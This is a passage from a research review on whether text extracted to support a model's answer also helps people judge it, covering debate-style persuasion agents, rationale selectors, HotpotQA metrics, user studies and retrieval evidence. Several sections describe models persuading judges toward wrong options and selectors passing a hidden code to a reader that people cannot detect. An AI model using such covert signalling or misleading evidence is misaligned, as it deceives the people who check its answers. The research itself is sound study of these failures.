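| Search with a word-similarity judge (fastText) | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| Search with BERT-base as judge | 69.9 | 83.8 |
| Search with BERT-large as judge | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| Learned agent predicting BERT-base's probability | 71.6 | 77.8 |
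| Sentences most similar to the question alone (fastText) | 69.7 | 79.1 |
| First few sentences of the passage | 61.8 | 68.5 |
| Question and options only | 52.5 | 43.3 |

Perez and colleagues point out that workers kept about 90% of their accuracy while reading about 20% of the sentences. The 90% figure overstates how much the sentences helped, because workers answered 52.5% of the RACE questions correctly without any text. The full passage raised accuracy by 29.8 points, and the best agents' sentences raised it by 20.7, about 70% as much. On DREAM, the same calculation gives about 80%.

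Agents that compare words gave the best RACE result, 73.2%, ahead of those that use BERT. Picking the sentences most similar to the question, without trying to support any option, gave 69.7%. Therefore, once workers could compare sentences for different options, choosing those sentences to convince a neural judge made little difference on RACE.

On DREAM, workers answered much more accurately with sentences chosen to convince BERT-base than with those chosen to convince BERT-large, although BERT-large is the better reader. Perez and colleagues explain this with the results for single sentences. The BERT-large agent was more convincing overall, but it was more convincing than the BERT-base agent only when it supported wrong options (38.7% against 34.6%), and less convincing when it supported right ones (79.4% against 82.5%).

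### True or false from a fifth of a passage

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, tested people on MultiRC itself. Their method, FRESH, starts with a model that reads whole passages and labels each answer option true or false. FRESH uses this model's attention or gradients to score the importance of every word, then keeps about a fifth of the passage, either the unbroken stretch with the highest total score or the highest-scoring words wherever they occur. Another model then learns to answer from the kept words alone. The human evidence in this version of MultiRC is of similar length, averaging 18% of the passage.

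The researchers took 100 test items and showed each selection of sentences to three Mechanical Turk workers. The workers labelled the answer option true or false, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and rated how easy the text was to read and understand from 1 to 5. In one MultiRC item in the paper, the question is what the only difference is between a mirror reflection and the actual image, and the answer option is "It is exactly the same". A reader can reject it after finding the sentence that says a reflection is reversed.

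Accuracy in the table is the share of items that the majority of the three workers labelled correctly. The older selector, from 2016, trains the selecting and answering parts together.

| Text shown to workers | Accuracy | Confidence | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evidence | 0.87 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| Random, unbroken | 0.65 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered words | 0.58 | 2.56 | 2.39 |
| Older selector, unbroken | 0.57 | 2.90 | 3.63 |
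| Older selector, scattered words | 0.66 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| FRESH, unbroken | 0.69 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered words | 0.65 | 2.60 | 2.50 |

Workers were far more accurate with human evidence than with anything a model had selected. With FRESH's best selections, they got only four more items right out of 100 than with a random stretch of the same length, a difference that could easily be chance, and they were slightly less confident.

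The answering model, by contrast, scored almost as well with FRESH's unbroken stretches as with full passages, with a macro F1 of 0.67 compared with 0.68. But the model may have relied mainly on the question and the answer option, as DeYoung and colleagues' failed word selector probably did. If so, its score is a poor measure of how useful the selected text was, and the results don't clearly show that the text helped the model but not people.

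Jain and colleagues conclude that FRESH's selections are reasonably plausible, because people did about as well with them as the model did. The results with random text make this hard to accept for MultiRC, but it fits better for film reviews, which they tested in the same way. Workers could tell whether a review was positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.92 from FRESH's unbroken stretches, 0.84 from random stretches and 0.99 from human evidence. Film reviews tend to be redundant, as Carton and colleagues found, so even a random stretch often reveals the verdict.

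With all three automatic methods, workers reported more confidence when they read an unbroken stretch of text than when they read scattered words. For the older selector, confidence rose from 2.45 to 2.90 while accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.57. Readable text apparently made people surer of their answers even when it did not contain what they needed. Whole sentences are similarly readable, so a user's confidence in them may be a poor guide to their value as evidence.

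### Training a model on what people marked

If people do well with evidence that other people have marked, a model that learns from such markings might give better explanations. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) tested this in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* with two neural networks that label film reviews as positive or negative. Both networks give each sentence a weight. One learned its weights from sentences that annotators had marked in 1,800 reviews, and the other learned its weights, known as attention, without them.

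Strout and colleagues used the 166 test reviews that both networks had labelled correctly. They showed Mechanical Turk workers two copies of each review with its label. Each copy had highlights on the three sentences that one of the networks weighted most heavily. The workers said which highlights better supported the label or called them equal, and at least two reliable workers had to agree.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
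|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human markings, against attention alone | 43.47% | 20.48% | 36.14% |
| Attention alone, against random sentences | 57.23% | 15.66% | 27.12% |

Workers preferred the network trained on human markings for about 72 reviews and the network with attention alone for 34, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The examples suggest why. For one positive review, the network with attention alone highlighted a sentence about a marriage between two prestigious families, which only describes the plot, while the network trained on human markings highlighted "the performances are absolutely breathtaking." Training on human markings also raised accuracy slightly, from 88.5% to 90.0%.

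In this study, training for agreement with annotators therefore also led to sentences that people preferred. But Strout and colleagues did not test whether the sentences could convince anyone of the label. The workers already knew the label, which was always correct, and could read the whole review.

They also looked at a few reviews that both networks had mislabelled. The network trained on human markings tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong label, while the other network more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct one. There were too few of these reviews to draw a firm conclusion. If the pattern holds, the explanations that people prefer would also make the network's mistakes harder to notice.

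### Whether better scores lead to better judgements

A direct test of evidence F1 has to compare it with how well people judge a system's answers. In *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020) made this comparison on HotpotQA, a collection of 113,000 questions. Each question comes with ten Wikipedia paragraphs, and a system has to combine sentences from two of them. It returns an answer and the sentences that support it.

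One question is about the area of the desert that surrounds the town of Ghanzi. The annotated evidence is a sentence placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert and another giving the desert's area as 900,000 km². A system answered correctly but returned the sentence about Ghanzi's location and an irrelevant one about the town's size. Its evidence F1 is 0.5, but a user cannot check the answer because neither returned sentence gives the desert's area.

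Schuff and colleagues propose two scores for such failures. The answer-location score, LocA, is

LocA = I / (A + O)

where A is the number of answers, I is the number that come from inside the selected sentences, and O is the number that come from outside them. The fact-removal score, FARM, works more like comprehensiveness:

FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k))

Here c_rel(k) is the share of answers that change when the evaluator removes up to k selected sentences, and c_irr(k) is the share that change when it removes up to k other sentences. With k = 4, 77.06% of the baseline system's answers changed in the first case and 16.39% in the second, so FARM(4) is 0.7706 / 1.1639, or 0.66. Neither score requires annotated evidence or even a correct answer, so a system can score well by showing which sentences led it to a mistake.

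The researchers compared the baseline with two systems of their own. The select-and-forget system chooses sentences and then answers from those alone. The coupled system uses the baseline's design, but training penalises it when the answer and the evidence do not belong together. In the user study, 40 people each saw 25 questions with the answers and evidence from one system, or from the annotations, and said whether each answer was correct. The table's evidence and answer scores are for the whole development set, and its last two rows show the change from the baseline in the user study.

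| Measure | Baseline | Select-and-forget | Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence F1 | 79.3 | 80.1 | 75.6 |
| Evidence recall | 85.3 | 85.5 | 93.3 |
| Joint F1 (answer and evidence) | 52.5 | 50.7 | 49.7 |
| FARM(4) | 66.2 | 75.5 | 73.3 |
| LocA | 60.5 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Correct judgements by users | – | +9.17% | +10.79% |
| Wrong answers that users thought correct | – | −9.25% | −6.43% |

The coupled system had the lowest evidence F1, but people judged its answers most accurately. It returned more sentences than necessary, which lowered its precision, but it rarely missed an annotated one.

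Across the three systems, evidence F1 had a correlation of −0.49 with the share of correct judgements, and joint F1, which ranks systems on the HotpotQA leaderboard, had a correlation of −0.97. The correlation was 0.63 for evidence recall, 0.92 for LocA and 0.93 for FARM(4). With only three systems, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so none of these is significant. Schuff and colleagues also designed both new systems to tie answers to evidence, which is what their new scores measure. The study shows that a system with a lower evidence F1 can help people more, but not how often this happens.

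*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, larger study of ten systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random evidence. Five workers per system, 75 in all, each rated 25 answers. Among other things, they rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and understand how the system had reached it.

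Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. Joint F1 correlated moderately with how well people thought they understood the way the system reached its answer, so the standard scores are weak guides to the ratings but not useless. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, put the scores for answers in one group with people's ratings of correctness. Evidence F1 was in a group that contained only automatic scores. All the ratings of explanations were in another group, along with LocA, joint precision and joint recall.

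They also found that joint F1 correlated less with people's ratings for later leaderboard submissions, and in some periods correlated negatively. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people start to aim for it. The ten real systems are spread over several years, so each time window contains few of them and the decline is suggestive at best. The ratings also record whether people felt that an explanation helped, not whether they judged the answer correctly.

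### Checking a language model's answers

Newer experiments usually start with an answer from a language model and ask people to check it. People seem to use evidence for this when they have it. Sun describes a fact-checking study, *Show Me the Evidence* (2026), in which participants saw a claim and a model's verdict, could click to open two evidence passages, and then accepted or declined the verdict. Most participants (64%) opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any. Some participants also received a written explanation, but they still relied mainly on the passages.

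Marking the evidence can make people too trusting. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted language models to mark a question's key facts in both the question and the answer. They then had 63 students each check ten answers to arithmetic problems and questions about texts, with up to two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the marks as coloured highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

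| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Students' accuracy when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Students' accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made students faster and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. They accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without. If these rates held generally, highlights would raise overall accuracy only when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues expect a benefit in practice because models are usually right, but the extra errors all occur when the model is wrong, which is when checking matters most. In their experiment, unlike the one by Perez and colleagues, students could read the complete question and the model's reasoning as well as the marked facts.

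*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing extracted text. In the study, 162 people checked details that an AI system had taken from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer and the name of the detail, as ranked by BM25, a word-matching formula common in search engines. A third group read a language model's explanation of the answer.

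| What people could consult | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 91% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 84% | about 19% |
| Language model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 98% | about 60% |

The averages in the first three columns of figures come from Irons and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from those averages and the 30% share of wrong answers, so they are approximate. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people made very different kinds of mistakes depending on what they were shown. People with an explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers, although the model's explanations sometimes included reasons why an answer was incorrect. People with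 extracted paragraphs accepted the fewest wrong answers but also rejected more right ones than people with the full article.

The paragraphs also had less effect on people than the results on RACE might suggest. When the AI's answer was wrong, the search retrieved the text most similar to that answer, much as an agent looks for a sentence to support a wrong option. But BM25 only matches shared words and does not estimate whether a paragraph would persuade anyone. The articles also gave the wrong answers less support, because the researchers had asked a language model to invent those answers. For one article about a study in Scotland, the wrong answer gave the location as "Alberta, Canada", and three paragraphs from that article could do little to make Alberta believable.

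## Why a sentence can move a model and leave a person unconvinced

Perez and colleagues found that sentences chosen for their effect on a model usually convince people as well, at least on exam questions. The exceptions have several causes, and researchers have proposed remedies for each. They have tested most of these remedies on models but only a few on people.

### Matching words without support

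One RACE question asks the test-taker to complete "You lost your keys. You may call". The text contains the notice "Found a set of keys. Please call Jane at 5019999." Wang and colleagues report in their error analysis that the extractor instead returned a neighbouring sentence, "Please call 5016666", which supports a wrong option.

The extractor was trained on silver evidence, which rewards shared words, and its input includes all the options but not which one is correct. Both phone sentences share "call" with the question and a number with an option, so word matching cannot separate them. A person who reads "Please call 5016666" doesn't know what the owner of that number has found. On average, the extractor found 67.9% of the annotated sentences for the RACE questions, so it often had the right evidence but added sentences that supported something else. Wang and colleagues suggest filtering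 out such sentences with more linguistic rules, instead of extracting a fixed number per question, but they did not test this.

Matching words survives training because it often leads to the correct answer. Glockner and colleagues measured how far it goes on MultiRC with a rule that gives each sentence the score

r = 0.4q + 1.0a

where q is the number of words the sentence shares with the question and a is the number it shares with the answer option. The rule picks the sentence with the highest score and passes only the overlap counts to a simple classifier, which labels the option true or false. Its F1, averaged over the two labels, was 58.1. BERT scored about 68 with the full paragraph, and labelling every option false gives 36.3. Counting words therefore covers about 70% of the distance between a fixed guess and BERT.

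Glockner and colleagues also checked how often their single-sentence models chose a sentence that the annotators had marked. The table gives the percentages for their best models with and without human evidence labels.

| Correct label | Model's label | Without human labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 79.4 | 86.5 |
| True | False | 62.3 | 78.2 |
| False | True | 45.9 | 52.4 |
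| False | False | 36.2 | 80.3 |

When the model without human labels correctly rejected an option, it usually presented a sentence that no annotator had marked. It could reject an option just because nothing in the text matched it. A standard BERT model behaved similarly. After Glockner and colleagues deleted all the annotated sentences from the paragraphs, it still labelled 81.8% of the false options correctly, but only 28.4% of the true ones. A person who sees an unrelated sentence beside a rejected option has no reason to reject that option.

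Training on human labels largely fixed which sentences the model chose for rejected options, but hardly improved its answers. Its choices still followed word overlap, though for options it labelled false, it now picked sentences that shared words with the question but not the option. Glockner and colleagues recommend adding unanswerable questions to future datasets, so that a model cannot treat missing support as an answer.

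### Shortcuts through questions that need several sentences

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from HotpotQA, where each question comes with ten paragraphs and is supposed to need two of them. The question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. One paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another gives the bonobo's former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without knowing anything about the reserve.

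An extractor designed to help a model could return only the sentence with the bonobo's former name. A person reading it gets a possible answer but no link to the reserve. They also can't see that the other paragraphs mention no other animal that could be the answer, which made the shortcut safe.

To see how common such shortcuts are, Min and colleagues trained a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately and answers from the one that seems most likely to contain the answer. Its F1 was 67.1, close to the 69.8 of the best system on the leaderboard at the time. When they cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, the model still scored 52.1.

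People can take the same shortcuts when they have the surrounding text. Graduate students in language processing scored an F1 of 87.4 on 200 questions when they saw all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 without one of the two necessary paragraphs. Min and colleagues then examined 100 questions by hand and found that only 27 required both paragraphs. In 35, the other paragraphs contained no plausible alternative, and in 26, part of the question was redundant. Another 8 were ordinary one-step questions, and 4 had faulty or ambiguous answers.

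The obvious remedy is to use more tempting alternatives. Min and colleagues replaced the eight irrelevant paragraphs with ones that their model mistook for likely sources of the answer, and its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining the model on paragraphs chosen the same way brought its F1 back up to 60.1. When the replacements were restricted to the same type of subject, such as people for a question about a person, F1 was 40.7 before retraining and 58.4 after. Either the model had found other shortcuts, or the new paragraphs were still too easy to rule out.

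These tests show that a model can do well without combining facts, but not whether it combines them when it has them all. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a test for this in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*. It splits the annotated evidence into two parts and runs the model twice, each time with one part missing. If the more confident of the two answers is correct, the model did not need to connect the parts.

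The cake question can illustrate the test, with invented probabilities. The evidence is that Tom owns a dog called Biscuit and that Biscuit ate the cake. Without the sentence about Tom owning Biscuit, a neural reader might answer "Nina" with a probability of 0.60. Without the sentence about Biscuit eating the cake, it might answer "Tom" with a probability of 0.85, because he is the only dog owner in the text. The more confident answer is correct, although the neural reader never had both facts at once. A person who saw only that Tom owns a dog could make the same guess, but would have no evidence that the dog ate anything.

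XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. Trivedi and colleagues attribute only 17.5 of those points to combining facts, roughly the same as for a much simpler baseline. This estimate may be too low, because a model that learned one of the facts in training can combine it with the text and still fail their test.

The same problem affects evidence F1. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on texts that each lacked part of the evidence, then merged its selections. The merged selections matched the annotated paragraphs with an F1 of up to 91.2 and the annotated sentences with an F1 of up to 75.7. A system can therefore select most of the right sentences without relating them to one another.

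Trivedi and colleagues' remedy makes the model check whether the evidence is complete. For a question that requires two facts, the model sees one text with both facts and two texts that each lack one. It gets credit for its answer only if it correctly says which texts are sufficient. This lowered the score a model could get without connecting facts from 59.8 to 40.7, and they argue that the stricter scoring alone does not explain the fall. A model can still score more than 40 through shortcuts. The researchers also did not test whether models trained this way select evidence that people find more convincing.

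Glockner and colleagues used extracted sentences to look for shortcuts in MultiRC. They trained three models that each answer from a single sentence, then grouped the test items by how many of these models answered correctly. They then gave BERT the full paragraph for each item and tested it on each group.

| Single-sentence models that were right | Test items | F1 of BERT with the full paragraph |
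|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,314 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 1,114 | 65.7 |
| 1 | 779 | 43.9 |
| 0 | 641 | 11.8 |

Nearly half of the items are in the top row, although every MultiRC question is meant to need several sentences. BERT did very well on these items and very badly on those that no single-sentence model solved. BERT therefore probably often used the same shortcuts as the single-sentence models. This is not certain, because all of these models started from the same pre-trained BERT and may share other strengths and weaknesses, including the same wrong guesses.

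Later researchers tried to build questions that couldn't be answered with shortcuts. *MuSiQue* (2021) describes a collection made by joining single-step questions so that the answer to one is needed to understand the next, then selecting the combinations that require connecting the steps. But *BRIEF* (2024) warns that questions composed by a language model can look complex without requiring several sources, and it adds a step to filter them out. MuSiQue was still in use in 2026, when *Compositional Self-Improvement* reported tests on 2,417 of its questions, 405 of which have four steps.

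### Inputs that sway a model but mean little to people

Some sentences change a model's answer without giving even a partial reason for the new one. Perez and colleagues found an example in a RACE passage about Yueyang Tower, in China. The question is about an earlier name of the tower, and the correct answer is "South Tower". Two wrong options, "Xianmei Tower" and "Sanzui Tower", appear in the passage only as the names of nearby pavilions. The search agents for these options still found sentences that made the judge model choose them.

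Direct search is prone to this error because the sentence with the largest effect on the judge may be one the judge reacts to strangely. A learned agent predicts the effect from patterns across many passages, so it is less likely to choose such a sentence. This may explain its small lead over search in the test with people. Its sentences also worked better on other models. Judges that the learned agents had not trained against picked the supported option more than 46% of the time, compared with 25% without a sentence.

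Perez and colleagues also suggest showing the judge the sentences for several options together, so that real evidence can outweigh a misleading sentence. They write that this led to the correct answer in the Yueyang case, although their caption gives the letter of a wrong option.

A model can even be confident when its input makes no sense to people. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, measured the importance of each word by how much the model's confidence falls without it:

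importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

Here f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives its original answer y for input x. They removed the least important word, recalculated the scores, and repeated this as long as the answer stayed the same. One would expect the remaining words to be the ones that matter.

For SQuAD, they shortened the question and left the passage intact. One passage says that the inventor Nikola Tesla received money from John Jacob Astor for a lighting system and spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. They cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to the single word "did". The model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

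Feng and colleagues gave the shortened inputs to online workers, who did much worse than with the originals. The workers preferred a shortened SQuAD question to one with the same number of words removed at random only 53.7% of the time. The model gave the same answers before and after shortening, so no one could tell from its success that the question had become unusable to people.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues trained the models to be unsure about such inputs. The new training objective was to maximise

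Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct answers on normal inputs x. The second rewards high entropy H on shortened inputs x̃, meaning probability spread more evenly over the possible answers. λ sets the balance between the two. Feng and colleagues then shortened the inputs again with the retrained models. The table shows how well people answered, as F1 for SQuAD and as a percentage for the other tasks. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the VQA task is to answer questions about images.

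| Task | Full input | Shortened, original model | Shortened, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

Retraining hardly changed the models' accuracy on normal inputs, but it increased the average length of the shortened SQuAD questions from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The Tesla question became "spend Astor money on ?", which a person can understand. Retraining is one of the few remedies researchers have tested on people, and it closed about 40% of the gap on SQuAD but much less on SNLI.

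These strange inputs affect more than one model. Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened SNLI inputs to a second model with a different design, and it made the same prediction for 81.3% of them. Evidence that leads several models to the same prediction may therefore still be useless to people, so testing it on a second model doesn't replace testing it with people.

### A code between the selector and the reader

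In a select-then-predict model, the part that selects the text and the part that reads it often learn together. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained such a model to predict the ratings in beer reviews without any human evidence labels. Training minimises the average of

cost = (predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ₁ × (selected words) + λ₂ × (breaks)

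A break is a point where the selection starts or stops between two neighbouring words. The first term favours selections that lead to the right rating, and the other two favour short, unbroken ones. The formula does not require the selected words to be a reason for the rating.

In a toy example, the reader classifies a review as positive (1) or negative (0) from the selected words, with blanks in place of the rest. One selector picks a word that expresses the opinion. Another determines the label from the whole review, then picks the last word if the review is positive and the first if it is negative. Suppose the reader predicts both labels perfectly with either selector, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.01.

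| Review | Label | Selection | Words | Breaks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This beer has a lovely amber colour | 1 | lovely | 1 | 2 | 0.03 |
| This beer has a lovely amber colour | 1 | colour | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| That pint looked dull and murky tonight | 0 | murky | 1 | 2 | 0.03 |
| That pint looked dull and murky tonight | 0 | That | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

The code has the lower penalty because a word at either end of the review needs only one break. The neural reader only has to detect which end is visible, but a person who sees "colour" or "That" learns nothing about the beer.

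A selector that must pick whole sentences can still signal the answer to the model through which sentence it picks. If it picks one of 14 sentences, it can send 14 different signals, and a true-or-false question needs only two. A person could read the selected sentence easily, but its content need not support the answer.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, describe the code based on the first and last words and call this kind of failure degeneration. They also observed something like it in practice when one model, given a negative review of a beer's appearance, selected little more than a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no". That model's selector had received a prediction based on the full text, which makes it easier to pass on the answer.

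Lei and colleagues' own results were much better. In their tests on appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention-based method. Yu and colleagues suggest that predicting a rating on a scale gives the selector more detailed feedback than choosing between two labels, so a code is less likely to develop. The 96.3% is also generous, since a comma counts as correct if it comes from the right sentence.

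Yu and colleagues' remedy adds a third model, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector left out. The selector now pays a penalty unless this model does clearly worse than the reader:

penalty = max(Lₚ − L꜀ + h, 0)

Lₚ is the reader's prediction loss, L꜀ is the complement predictor's loss, and h is the required gap. Suppose h is 0.5 in the toy example. If the selector picks the code, "lovely" and "murky" are still in the leftover text, so the complement predictor can be as accurate as the reader. Both losses are then close to 0, and the penalty is 0.5. If the selector picks the opinion words, the complement predictor may have to guess between two labels. Its loss is then about 0.69, and the penalty is 0.

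Yu and colleagues prove that a selection that is sufficient, complete and compact minimises the combined loss. They also report better predictions and selections in their experiments. For the negative beer review, the full model chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing", which most people would accept as reasons.

The remedy can still fail. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that the selector can return the opinion words together with the code, such as both "lovely" and "colour" in the toy example. The leftover text then no longer reveals the label, so the selector avoids the penalty. But the neural reader may still look only at which end of the review is visible and ignore the word that would convince a person.

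Zheng and colleagues also tested how predictable selectors are, using two models that classify sentences from film reviews. They replaced one word at a time with a close synonym, such as "writer" with "author", and kept the cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selection changed in 33.5% of these cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. After seeing ten examples, graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give. These results suggest that people would find it hard to notice if the models used a code, though they don't prove that the models did.

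*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several later remedies for degeneration, such as giving the reader some information about the full text or having the selector and the reader share a text encoder. It still treats both degeneration and a second failure, in which the selected text is meaningless, as open problems for models built on pre-trained language models. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports that the shared encoder brought the largest improvement among the methods it compares, but repeats the warning that some of these methods cannot guarantee success.

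*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* also links degeneration to spurious correlations that can arise even in clean datasets. In the toy example, the last word of each original review may be unrelated to the label. It becomes a perfect clue only because the selector shows it for positive reviews and hides it for negative ones, so cleaning the reviews would not remove the correlation.

### Facts that the reader already has

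A model can fill a gap in the evidence with knowledge from its training, which makes the gap hard to notice. In MultiRC, the correct option for a question about what we see when we see lightning is "The discharge of electrons". Glockner and colleagues give the two sentences needed to support it: "Eventually the electrons are discharged" and "This is what we see as lightning." The first shares two key words with the option, and a language model may already associate them with lightning. The model could therefore accept the option from that sentence alone, while a person who has never studied electricity needs the second sentence to connect the discharge to lightning.

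Sometimes the text does not contain the fact needed to answer a question. Wang and colleagues describe a RACE question that asks what "figure out" means, where no sentence in the passage justifies the correct option. The extractor still returned sentences in which someone talks about feeling lonely or excited. A neural reader that learned the phrase in training could answer correctly whatever the extractor returned. Wang and colleagues suggest predicting whether the text can answer a question before extracting evidence, but leave this to future work.

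One way to recover missing links is to let the model choose more than one sentence. Glockner and colleagues tested versions of their model that could choose up to two. Without human evidence labels, these versions picked two sentences in at most 1.3% of cases, even on MultiRC. Glockner and colleagues partly blame the way the model combines sentences. But training only on correct answers also does little to reward adding a sentence that explains who "he" is if the model can answer without it.

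With human labels, the model did choose pairs of sentences on MultiRC. Its evidence F1 was 51.4, 5.3 points higher than that of the version limited to one sentence, but its answer F1 was 1.9 points lower. It gave both a correct answer and a complete set of annotated sentences for only 7.1% of the items, so even this version would usually leave a person without part of the evidence.

Returning several sentences can also create false links. In the Mary paragraph, sentence 12 is about her boyfriend Rick, and sentence 15 says "He stalks Mary many ways." If an extractor returns only these, "he" seems to mean Rick. Glockner and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit combinations of sentences taken out of context, and recommend always showing the evidence in its original context. They did not test this recommendation on people. The context would let users look for the missing information,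 but they would have to notice that something was missing. The students in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong answers when facts were highlighted, even though they could read the whole question.

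## Passages that help a language model and passages people judge relevant

In retrieval-augmented generation, the extractor is a search step that picks passages from a large collection such as Wikipedia, and the reader is a language model. The passages are often about 100 words long, and the answer is usually free text instead of a choice among options.

Researchers designed the usual scores for search engines with human users in mind, and these scores reward lists that place passages judged relevant near the top. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) describes how this changes with retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model reads the search results and the user judges only the finished answer. As with extracted sentences, the question is then whether the passages that help a model answer are also ones that people judge relevant or find convincing.

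### Which of two conflicting passages a model follows

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected yes-or-no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They used GPT-4 to write the questions and Google searches to find paragraphs for each side. They then tested five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat. The final set for Llama 2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

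Each model received a question with one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and had to answer from those alone. The win rate of a "yes" paragraph is

WR(p, q) = average over opposing paragraphs p′ of 1[f(p, p′, q) = yes]

where f is the model's answer and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a paragraph meets five opponents, once in each order, and the model answers "yes" in seven of the ten trials. Its win rate is 0.7.

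Paragraphs closer in meaning to the question had higher win rates in every model except GPT-4. Reading difficulty and vocabulary size made no difference. Wan and colleagues then had another model edit the "yes" paragraphs, and compared the effects with those of a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone had little effect or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially, although such a line gives a person no new reason to believe the paragraph.

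Wan and colleagues conclude that the models relied too much on relevance and ignored features that matter to people. The evidence about people comes from earlier studies of how they judge websites, since nobody rated these paragraphs. The models also did not receive a page's web address, publication date or layout, which people can use to judge a source.

They also asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, from 1 to 5. The ratings had little correlation with the win rates, so they were a poor guide to whether a paragraph would change a model's answer.

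### Newer models and the source of a passage

Later work put the source back in. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families two tables about the same fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one fact, such as the person's nationality. Because the facts were invented, no model could know the answer from training. The effect of naming the sources is

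source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

where P(A) is the probability of the answer in table A. If it rises from 0.50 to 0.65 when table A comes from a government registry and table B from a social media user, the source preference is 0.15.

Eleven of the 13 models gave more weight to governments and newspapers than to private individuals and social media users. Many people would do the same, so the earlier finding that models ignore signs of credibility does not extend to named sources. But repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference, even though repetition adds no evidence. Extra training reduced the repetition effect by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

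Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which source was more credible, without showing them conflicting tables. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour and significantly stronger. In 38, it was significant in the opposite direction. Stated and actual preferences therefore matched more often than in Wan and colleagues' test, perhaps because sources are easier to rank than paragraphs.

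These open models are weaker than the best models of late 2026. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) reports tests of models on 3,602 questions, each with a fixed set of research abstracts. In about 69% of the failures, the model did not commit to a main conclusion. Stronger models more often reached a conclusion that the evidence supported, but not the one experts had prioritized. Better models may therefore read evidence more accurately and still weigh it differently from specialists.

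People also find such conflicts hard. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) reports a small test in which four language-processing researchers judged claims from a set of 20 and often answered "unsure". Reliable background information about the media outlets improved their accuracy.

### Scoring a passage by the answer it leads to

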